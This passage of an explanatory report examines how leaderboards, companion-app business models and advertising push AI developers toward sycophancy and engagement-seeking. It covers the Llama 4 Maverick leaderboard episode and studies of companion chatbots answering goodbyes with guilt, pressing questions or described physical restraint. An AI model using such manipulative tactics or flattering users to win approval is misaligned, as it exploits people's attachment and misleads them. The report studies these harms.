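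Access to Arena data was unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the researchers counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding the two categories gives 38.6%.

### Publishing the best of many versions

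A developer can also enter many private versions of a model and publish only the one that scores best. Some of that version's lead will be luck, and the size of that share can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

When two models are almost evenly matched, one percentage point of votes equals about 7 rating points. After 1,000 votes, chance typically moves a model's share of wins by about 1.6 percentage points (0.5 ÷ √1,000), or about 11 rating points. An error with a standard deviation of 10 points is therefore realistic for a model that has recently joined.

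Suppose a company enters 27 versions that are equally good. The chance that any one of them scores less than 19.5 points above its true rating is about 97.5%. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.975²⁷, or about half. The best of them is therefore as likely as not to appear at least 19.5 points too strong, and on average it appears about 20 points too strong. Most of the gain comes from the first few versions:

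| Equal versions tested | Average error of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A model rated 20 points above another is expected to win 53% of their head-to-head votes. Users would hardly notice this difference, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

Singh and colleagues collected battles from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 private models from Meta in March alone, just before it released Llama 4. Over the whole period, they found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. As they disclose in the paper, most of them worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

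They also tried the tactic themselves. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena pointed out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were consistent with equal strength. That is true, but a company can still rank higher by publishing only the better score.

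The main dispute was over the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues reported their simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the simulated gain depends on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. The arithmetic above gives about 14 points in that case, so LMArena's estimate is plausible, and the 100-point figure looks far too high for luck alone.

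LMArena also argued that any larger gain must come from a real improvement in the model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. Whether this answers the criticism depends on how the versions differ. Suppose the 27 versions' true scores with voters have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the random error is still 10 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the best version appears about 45 points above the average. About 9 of those points are luck and would disappear with new votes, leaving 36.

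Those 36 points reflect a real preference among voters for that version. But if the versions differ mainly in length and chattiness, the company has found its most ingratiating model, and collecting more votes will remove the effect of luck but still confirm the choice. This selection for voters' taste is more relevant to sycophancy than the statistical effect, although most of the dispute concerned the statistics.

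### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models in early April 2025. Its announcement of the larger one, Maverick, promoted "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", as Willison quotes it. (Arena's scale comes from the older Elo rating system.) That score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta gave developers a different version to download.

Users soon noticed that the downloadable Maverick behaved differently from the one on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji. They said Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). With style control, the experimental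 version fell from second place to fifth. The released version ranked 32nd when the operators tested it.

The drop from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality, because the score differences between models were often marginal, according to The Decoder. The released model was still fairly capable, ranking 15th of 101 models at its release by the capability index on Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page.

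Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions, had optimised this one for chat, and was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard had no specific rule against customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". However, Meta omitted that the score did not apply to the model people could download.

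Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. He attributed the uneven quality people saw to services that were still adjusting their versions of the model. As he left the company, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in those involved.

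The episode shows that a large company thought a high rank was worth building a special model for. It is weaker evidence that leaderboards make everyday assistants worse, because Meta released the plainer model for download. In this case, tuning for votes did more to mislead people choosing a model than to harm users.

### What the operators changed

The operators revised their rules after the two controversies. Their September leaderboard policy states that companies may test several versions before release (LMArena, 2025). They also began to mark a model's score as "preliminary" if voters had judged the model anonymously before its release, until enough new votes arrive. They had earlier planned to do this only when a company tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to wait for 2,000 new votes. The adopted rule covers every model tested anonymously before release but doesn't specify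 the number of votes.

Arena then addressed the problem that Maverick had exposed. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wanted a public score for a model before its general release had to confirm in writing that it would release an identical one. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models, which answers a complaint by Singh and colleagues that its operators had quietly dropped 205 models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

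However, Arena did not adopt the researchers' two proposals on private testing: to publish every private score permanently and to cap private versions at, for example, three at a time. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a company test multiple versions if Arena has the capacity, receive the results privately, and withdraw a version before testing ends. The preliminary tag helps with best scores that are high partly by luck, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing the version that best suits voters' taste.

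Arena also corrects for more biases than it did in 2025. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of ordinary chats into contests between two models, and it has counted these votes since May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them, much as style control removes the effect of length. The changelog, which starts in July 2025, records no equivalent correction for tone or for agreement with the user, although the operators said in April 2025 that they would soon extend sentiment control to all categories.

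### Whether votes reward agreement

Sycophancy is distinct from length, formatting and cheerfulness, since a long, cheerful answer with headings can still tell a user that she is wrong. Showing that leaderboards reward sycophancy would require evidence that voters favour answers that agree with them more than the facts warrant.

The tone measurements can't show this because they combine praise with friendliness and candour with rudeness. LMArena's example of a very positive answer opens by calling the user's question delightful, which is mild flattery. In its example of a very negative answer, the user asks when Egypt crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model correctly replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense.

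Very negative answers also did surprisingly well, beating neutral answers 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena did not publish the number of contests behind each figure, and very negative answers are probably rare, so these percentages may be unreliable. Still, they don't support the idea that voters always punish a flat contradiction. The users who asked such questions may have been testing whether the model would fall for a trick, and so hoped for a blunt answer.

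The evidence on accuracy is better. In July 2026 Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Its system extracted more than 2 million checkable claims from answers, including claims from about 130,000 contests between text models, and used AI agents with web search to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. About 87% of the claims in text contests were true. By default, accuracy makes up 25% of the ranking's weight.

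Voters' preferences and factual accuracy were only weakly related. Most of the models voters liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy rose. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply, Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, and OpenAI and Grok models rose or stayed level. Nearly every developer's models became more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's also became steadily more accurate.

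A developer that trained only to win votes would therefore have little reason to make its model more accurate. But inaccurate answers aren't necessarily sycophantic. Arena's explanation is that long answers full of facts look thorough and win votes, while each added fact is another chance to be wrong. Voters who can't check the claims may reward apparent thoroughness even if they aren't looking for agreement.

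There is little evidence on whether praise itself wins votes. A commenter on the blog thezvi, drawing on the Maverick contests, gave a recipe for winning on the leaderboard that began with praising the user, but this is one person's impression of a model that Meta had deliberately tuned to please. The human votes in the Meta study described earlier slightly favoured agreeable answers, but often because the user was right.

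There are also reasons to expect Arena to reward flattery less than everyday use does. Voters see exaggerated praise beside a plainer reply to the same question. The experiments on user preference found that people preferred flattery most clearly in conversations about personal problems, while the votes Arena now collects from ordinary chats lean towards coding and other hard prompts. On the other hand, unlike paid raters, Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up.

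Outsiders could test this directly, because Arena publishes part of its data. They could select contests in which the user asserts something checkably false, label which answer agrees with it, and add that label to the rating calculation as LMSYS did with length. A weight near zero would mean voters don't reward undeserved agreement when style is equal. A weight as large as the one for length would mean the leaderboard rewards developers for flattery. Arena has already sorted claims into true and false for its accuracy ranking, so much of the work is done.

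### The ranking's weight in 2026

In June 2026, Arena announced that its annualized revenue was $100 million, that more than 10 million people used it each month, and that they had cast over 82 million votes. According to the research firm Sacra, it earns this money by selling evaluations, including tests of unreleased models, to AI developers and other businesses. Some of the companies it ranks are therefore also its customers. Even a developer that doesn't care about the public ranking can pay Arena to learn which of its candidate versions people prefer, as OpenAI did with its own A/B tests.

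Arena's ranking tells buyers less than it did. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), a bank's summary of Arena's results, notes that the lead has changed dozens of times in three years and that the gaps between first and tenth place are often too small to be statistically significant. A careful buyer would ignore such gaps, but they make a small gain more valuable to a developer, since 10 extra points might lift a model several places. Developers can therefore still have an incentive to polish style even when the ranking is weak evidence of quality.

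Arena has added measures that don't depend on voters' taste. Since June it has ranked agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, partly on how users behave, such as whether they download the agent's files or have to correct it. In October it introduced an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task. Neither measures sycophancy. But a ranking launched in July scores answers with reward models built from users' votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. If those votes favour long or flattering answers, the reward models probably will too.

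Many of the model versions that Arena ranks have labels such as "high" or "max", which indicate how much the model reasons before it answers. Users of free assistants may never encounter them. But in May Arena also added GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. With a model like that, leaderboard voters and ordinary users judge roughly the same product, so if its manner changed, an outsider couldn't tell from the change which group OpenAI was trying to please.

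## Companion apps built to keep users talking

Companion app makers sell conversation itself, which gives them a more direct reason to please people than the publicity an AI developer gets from a good leaderboard score. Replika offers each user one companion to get to know over time, while Character.AI offers millions of characters that its users have written. Both compete with apps such as Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz.

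### Why these apps need people to stay

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, according to De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Their sessions can last as long as those of video games, but many users eventually leave. For an app that lives on subscriptions, a simple formula shows what these departures cost:

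expected revenue per subscriber = monthly price ÷ share of subscribers who cancel each month

Suppose an app charges $10 a month and loses 20% of its subscribers each month. It can expect $50 from each subscriber. If it cuts the monthly loss to 16%, it can expect $62.50, a quarter more, without attracting any new customers.

Makers of general assistants also gain when fewer people cancel, but they can keep customers by offering an assistant that does tasks well. Someone who gets a tax question answered in two minutes may renew because it was quick. A companion has no task to finish, so its maker has little to offer except more conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that users spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT.

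An app's incentive to prolong conversations also depends on how it makes money. An app funded by advertising can show more ads during an extra ten minutes of chat, while one funded by subscriptions uses more computing power and benefits only if the extra time makes the user more likely to renew.

### Persona, memory and paid intimacy

Users start by choosing or shaping a persona, which on Character.AI may be a fictional character, a romantic partner, a mentor or a therapist. The persona changes what they expect of an answer. A user may want the truth about her business plan from an assistant, but she chooses a character written to adore her because she wants to be adored. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that about half of Replika users have a romantic relationship with their companion.

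Memory lets the character refer to earlier conversations, so a user who moves to another app loses that shared past. However, memory may do less than expected to make a companion enjoyable. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which some participants used an AI that could draw on their previous chats. They noticed its memory but found it no more engaging or likeable than other participants found an AI without memory. A warm manner also made the AI seem more personalised, even when it remembered nothing. Participants talked for only five to ten minutes a day, so the trial doesn't show how hard it is to leave a companion after several years.

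An app can also message users first, or reward them for returning on consecutive days, as many mobile games do. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor De Freitas and colleagues tested these features, so their experiments don't show how much the features add to retention.

Some apps charge extra for intimacy. Replika's users often fell in love with their companions and exchanged sexual messages with them, its former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. When the company began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Charging adults for erotic role-play isn't necessarily exploitative, but the risk of exploitation is greater when a company lets people become attached before it starts charging, because the most dependent users are the least able to refuse.

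### What the apps reply when a user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which gives the app a chance to keep them talking. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, 11.5% of those with the wellness app Flourish, and 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment with an AI companion. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

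The researchers then tested six popular apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. In 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and looked for six tactics:

- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon
- hinting that she would miss something
- claiming that her departure would hurt the companion
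- pressing her with questions
- ignoring the goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing her arm

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Showed advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the five apps other than Flourish was 37.4%. The two highest rates came from apps with advertising, as one would expect if advertising makes each extra minute more valuable, but Chai also showed advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five. Six apps are too few to settle whether advertising raises the rate. Flourish's makers designed it for mental health, sold no premium extras and run it as a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a social purpose. Its result shows that a companion app can let people leave,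 but we can't tell which of these differences explains the result.

The 37.4% figure applies only to conversations in which the user says goodbye. If between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations include a farewell, roughly 4% to 9% of all conversations would contain one of these tactics. The share could be higher among the most engaged users, who say goodbye more often. The most common tactic the researchers counted as manipulation was also the mildest, with replies such as "You're leaving already?" that would sound normal coming from a friend.

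The companies may not have intended these replies. On several of the apps the companions were popular characters, and on Character.AI users write the characters, so a possessive reply may come from a character written to be possessive. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics came from training for engagement, developers' instructions or the model itself. The source matters because engagement-seeking, as defined earlier, requires an aim. But a company that sees its usage rise has little reason to look for the cause and remove it.

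### What the goodbye tactics gain and cost

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion named Jessie. Participants then said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using it.

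| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint of something to miss | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressing questions | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "Leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claim of being hurt | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

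All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The Harvard Gazette reported that engagement after the goodbye rose as much as 14-fold. That multiple is large partly because people who got a polite goodbye hardly wrote anything more. The most effective tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds.

The hint worked by making people curious about what the companion had been about to say. The other tactics worked partly by making people angry, which led them to write more messages but not to stay longer. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" A company that counts messages would record these angry replies as engagement, though people did not stay out of enjoyment. A review of 250 of the conversations that continued found that people repeated that they were leaving in about three-quarters of them. In 43%, people replied politely, as they would to a person they didn't want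 to offend.

Two of the tactics, claims of hurt and physical restraint, made people much more likely to say they would quit and warn others, and to consider the company liable. The hint gained the most messages and time without measurably worsening any of these ratings. An A/B test that measured both usage and complaints would therefore favour the hint, so a company could adopt it without anyone intending to manipulate users.

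In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. However, the participants in these experiments were all paid, and they either talked to the companion once or only read about it. A long-term user might find the hint tiresome by the tenth time, or might stay longer out of guilt, which played no part in these brief encounters. The people who rated their intention to quit were also imagining an app they had never used.

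### What the OpenAI and MIT studies found about heavy use

The two studies that OpenAI ran with MIT in late 2024 looked at what happens to people who talk to a chatbot a lot. In one, a trial, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. They also had some people talk about whatever they liked, some about personal matters such as what they were grateful for, and some about impersonal matters such as the history of technology.

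Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who spent longer ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and more likely to use it compulsively, and they socialised less with other people.

These results don't show that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers randomised the voice and the subject but let people decide how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for a break-up during the study. Chatbot use and loneliness could also each increase the other. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a summary written jointly with OpenAI, calls these links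 correlations, not causes.

The randomised comparisons by Fang and colleagues are less alarming. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% longer than the 4.4 minutes for those using text, but they did not do detectably worse over the month. However, the extra time was under two minutes a day, far less than a devoted user of a companion app might spend. Average loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the fall may reflect the season or the holidays.

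*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,743 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and 2,333 other users. Heavy users were those who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. They were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset if its voice or personality changed, though these views were uncommon in both groups. The survey reached only people who chose to answer a pop-up on the ChatGPT website. Because it was taken at a single point in time, it can't show whether seeing ChatGPT as a friend led to heavy use or the reverse.

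Phang and colleagues also used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations. Most conversations had none, and much of the emotional content came from a small group of users, who would be hard to see in a company's averages.

### Enjoyment fades while attachment grows

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested the chatbot's manner more directly. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal calculations as it writes, to control how strongly Meta's Llama-3.1-70B tried to build a relationship, and set the strength with a multiplier, λ. At λ = −1 the model's replies were cold and formal, at 0 they were the same as usual, and at +1 they expressed emotion, claimed experiences of the model's own and showed personal interest in the user. The researchers assigned each of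 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths and had them talk to the model every weekday for four weeks.

In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the warmer versions less engaging and the colder ones more engaging. They found the two about equally helpful throughout.

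People with a warm version, however, showed more attachment than people with a cold version. They said they felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. In 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, an increase of about four percentage points. If people also discussed emotional topics with the warm version, the figure was one in 11, or about nine points.

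Because the pleasure of a warm manner can fade, a company that judged warmth from single conversations would overestimate how much people will enjoy it later. Measuring return visits might still lead a company to favour warmth, since attachment can bring people back after the pleasure has faded. AI companies collect both kinds of signal, and both could push them towards a companion-like manner even though it makes the assistant no more useful.

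The trial also gives some support to the idea, raised earlier for flattery, that users have a preferred level. Enjoyment and attachment were highest at about λ = 0.5 and fell as the model became more intense. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like λ = 0.28. If these results hold for other models, developers could still make people more attached by making their assistants warmer, up to a point. The preferred levels of warmth and flattery could differ, though.

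After four weeks, people who used a warm AI scored no better or worse on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being than people who used a cold one. The trial is therefore evidence that people can become attached to an AI that does them no lasting good, but only weak evidence that it harms them. Participants' sadness at parting also rose most in the last week, when they knew they were about to lose the AI, so it may partly be an ordinary reaction to the end of a routine.

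### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Some research supports the apps' claim that they help lonely people. De Freitas and colleagues, who documented the goodbye tactics, had earlier found that companions reduce loneliness, largely by making people feel heard. In one of those studies, participants talked to a GPT-4 companion every day for a week. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people also felt better right after talking to a warm AI than to a cold one, but the advantage shrank over the month. A companion could therefore cheer someone up briefly without making them less lonely in the long run.

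Companions may also be less habit-forming than their critics fear. The 2026 review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But a companion app could be less habit-forming than a word game and still take up time that people would rather have spent with friends.

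The longest study of the apps themselves is less encouraging. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The link is small. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity had about 0.17 standard deviations less contact with people. Each standard deviation of contact went with about 0.14 of well-being, so the expected loss by this route is:

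0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

The researchers measured contact with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots displaced friends or people with few friends turned to chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and the heaviest chatbot users were the least likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they can't know how the missing users fared.

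Zhang and colleagues also have some evidence on what keeps people using these apps. A quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped. Frequent, intensive use at the start predicted continued use, but using the chatbot mainly for companionship or sharing personal feelings with it did not. If this holds more widely, a daily habit may do more than intimacy to keep people using an app.

A 2026 trial found that ordinary assistants can also do social harm. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such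 as a recipe. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group.

The effect is small, and participants knew how long they had given up AI, which may have affected their answers. A quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with a seventh of the two-week group. General well-being did not improve. Even so, this is better evidence of cause than the OpenAI and MIT studies provide on heavy use, because the researchers randomly decided who would go without AI. The result also suggests that an assistant can displace human contact simply by being useful. Some of the loneliness that goes with chatbot use may therefore have nothing to do with flattery or features designed to hold attention.

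### What happens when a company removes a feature

De Freitas and colleagues report that users reacted with something like grief when Replika removed erotic role-play. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed discussions in five Reddit communities for users of companion apps, found that people's reactions depended on whom they held responsible for the loss and whether they thought it could be reversed. It also found that no major platform had designed a way to end these relationships.

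Such reactions make it harder for a company to correct a mistake. A company that makes its companion less intimate upsets its most attached users, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-4o. If a rival offers the old experience, those users can switch. Attachment to a particular character might instead keep them from leaving, since the rival can't supply that character. Neither De Freitas and colleagues nor the Reddit study counted how many people left for another app, so the effect of competition here is uncertain.

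OpenAI has given up companion business. Replika once ran on its technology, and around 2020 OpenAI's staff argued over whether that was safe. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do as they wished. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. It made that choice before ChatGPT existed, when it had no mass-market product and far less to lose.

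### How companion features reached general assistants

General assistants have become more like companions. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they tried to build a relationship with the user, and scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. A third of the British adults in the trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through products such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

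Competition could explain the rise in warmth, since no developer wants to have the coldest assistant. But developers could also have made their assistants warmer independently, by training on similar human ratings. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

xAI copied companion apps openly. In 2025 it gave Grok a "companions" mode whose default female character was a sexualised anime girl. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *The case for regulating AI companions*, called it the first direct attempt by a major AI developer to enter this market. He feared that a large developer could do more damage than a small app, because it has the means to train its models on users' behaviour at scale. He also guessed that OpenAI would follow if the characters proved profitable. He expected Google to hold back because he thought it much more averse to risk than the other large developers.

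OpenAI's October 2025 plan to allow erotic conversations would reverse its 2021 policy. The timing fits Goedecke's guess, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries link the plan to complaints that GPT-5 was cold, not to xAI. They describe an announcement, not a finished product. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being.

OpenAI had moved in this direction before xAI's characters appeared. In May 2024 it demonstrated a more humanlike voice mode that sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious during a livestream that staff cut the sound. Outside testers told the voice "I'll miss you" when their testing ended. xAI's companions therefore can't have been the original cause, though competition may still have been a motive, since OpenAI already had rivals in 2024.

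Some companion apps message users first to keep them company. OpenAI's dots also message users first, but about their email and calendar.

The ChatGPT feature closest to the goodbye tactics is the teaser, which OpenAI cut back in March 2026. Teasers appeal to the same curiosity as a companion's hint that it has one more thing to say. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, that hint kept people talking longest and did not make them more likely to say they would quit. If ChatGPT's users reacted to teasers in the same way, OpenAI gave up some usage even though few users would have quit over the teasers.

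## How revenue, lawsuits and rules change the reward

As with companion apps, the value of an hour of conversation to an AI assistant company depends on how the company earns its money. Lawsuits and laws can make that hour more expensive for the company, which has little reason to compete for usage that loses money.

### What one more hour is worth

The gain to a provider when a user talks to its assistant for an extra hour is roughly:

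value of the hour = advertising revenue + usage fees + (rise in the chance of renewal × value of a renewal) − computing cost − expected legal and reputational cost

The last term is the chance that the hour leads to a lawsuit or scandal, multiplied by what that would cost. Companies don't publish these figures by the hour, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a renewed subscription brings $50 of later profit, and an extra hour raises an undecided subscriber's chance of renewing by 0.2 percentage points. The renewal term is then 0.002 × $50, or 10 cents. The table gives each term in cents:

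| Business | Advertising | Usage fees | Renewal or upgrade | Computing | Legal and reputational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, undecided subscriber | 0 | 0 | +10 | −5 | −1 | +4 |
| Flat fee, loyal subscriber | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −1 | −6 |
| Free, no advertising | 0 | 0 | +1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Free, with advertising | +4 | 0 | +1 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Payment per use | 0 | +12 | 0 | −5 | −1 | +6 |
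| Company seats, useful hour | 0 | 0 | +10 | −5 | −1 | +4 |
| Company seats, wasted hour | 0 | 0 | −4 | −5 | −1 | −10 |

When a daily user pays a flat fee and would renew anyway, each additional message costs the provider money. A social media company, by contrast, spends very little to show another page and gains another place for an advertisement.

A flat fee therefore discourages engagement-seeking once a subscriber has formed a habit, but it doesn't discourage sycophancy. The most profitable subscriber is one who feels good about the assistant and seldom uses it. If a compliment in a two-minute conversation makes her feel that way, the provider can keep her at little cost.

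In this example, the provider loses 3 cents an hour on a free user without advertising and gains 1 cent an hour with it. Charging per use rewards long answers and extra steps, as long as the customer doesn't object to the bill. When a company buys seats for its staff, the provider has to satisfy the employer, who doesn't receive the assistant's compliments.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in early 2026. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that the December 2025 code red had delayed them. By October the ads had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Many may only have been experimenting. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an estimate that about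 60,000 were active in early October.

ChatGPT's ad revenue has grown quickly from a small base. In August, OpenAI announced an annualised rate of $1 billion in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November). The $3 billion rate may be a seasonal peak, as EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes. It is also only about 6% of the roughly $50 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI had at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

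These totals give a rough estimate of the advertising revenue from each free user. About 1.1 billion of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay, so $2 billion to $3 billion a year works out to $1.80 to $2.70 each. If each spent ten minutes a day on ChatGPT, or about 61 hours a year, that would be 3 to 4.5 cents an hour. The actual amounts vary widely, since some free users live where there are no advertisements. Users of Go, the cheapest paid plan, also see advertisements, so not all of the revenue comes from free users.

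Go costs $8 a month in the United States, so a free user who upgrades for a year brings in $96, as much as the advertisements shown to at least 35 free users. For now, OpenAI gains much more by persuading free users to pay than by prolonging their conversations. Flattery might help with either, but so would a higher message limit or a better image generator.

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), OpenAI promised that advertisements don't influence answers, that advertisers can't see conversations, and that it doesn't sell users' data to them. It also said it doesn't "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Only the Free and Go plans carry advertisements. In the test OpenAI described, they appeared below an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. OpenAI wouldn't show them to users it believed to be under 18, or near topics such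 as health, mental health and politics.

If OpenAI follows the last rule, the advertising incentive is weakest where flattery seems most likely to do harm. OpenAI earns nothing directly from advertisers on a conversation about a break-up or a delusion if it treats the conversation as a mental health topic. It still has an incentive to keep the user coming back, because someone who returns every evening for comfort may also ask about buying a laptop, and OpenAI does earn advertising revenue from that conversation.

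Even if OpenAI keeps its promise that advertisers don't influence answers, it could still earn more from an agreeable assistant. Suppose a user asks whether she deserves an expensive holiday after a hard year. An assistant that habitually agrees with people will tell her that she does, and a hotel's advertisement under that answer will work better than it would if the assistant had asked about her credit card debt. To avoid rewarding the agreeable answer, OpenAI would have to notice this pattern in its advertising figures and not act on it.

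OpenAI maintains that its advertisements remain distinct from ChatGPT's answers, but it has made them less conspicuous. Early advertisements came in a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label. By October, according to AdExchanger, the latest format had no box and only an oblique label off to the side.

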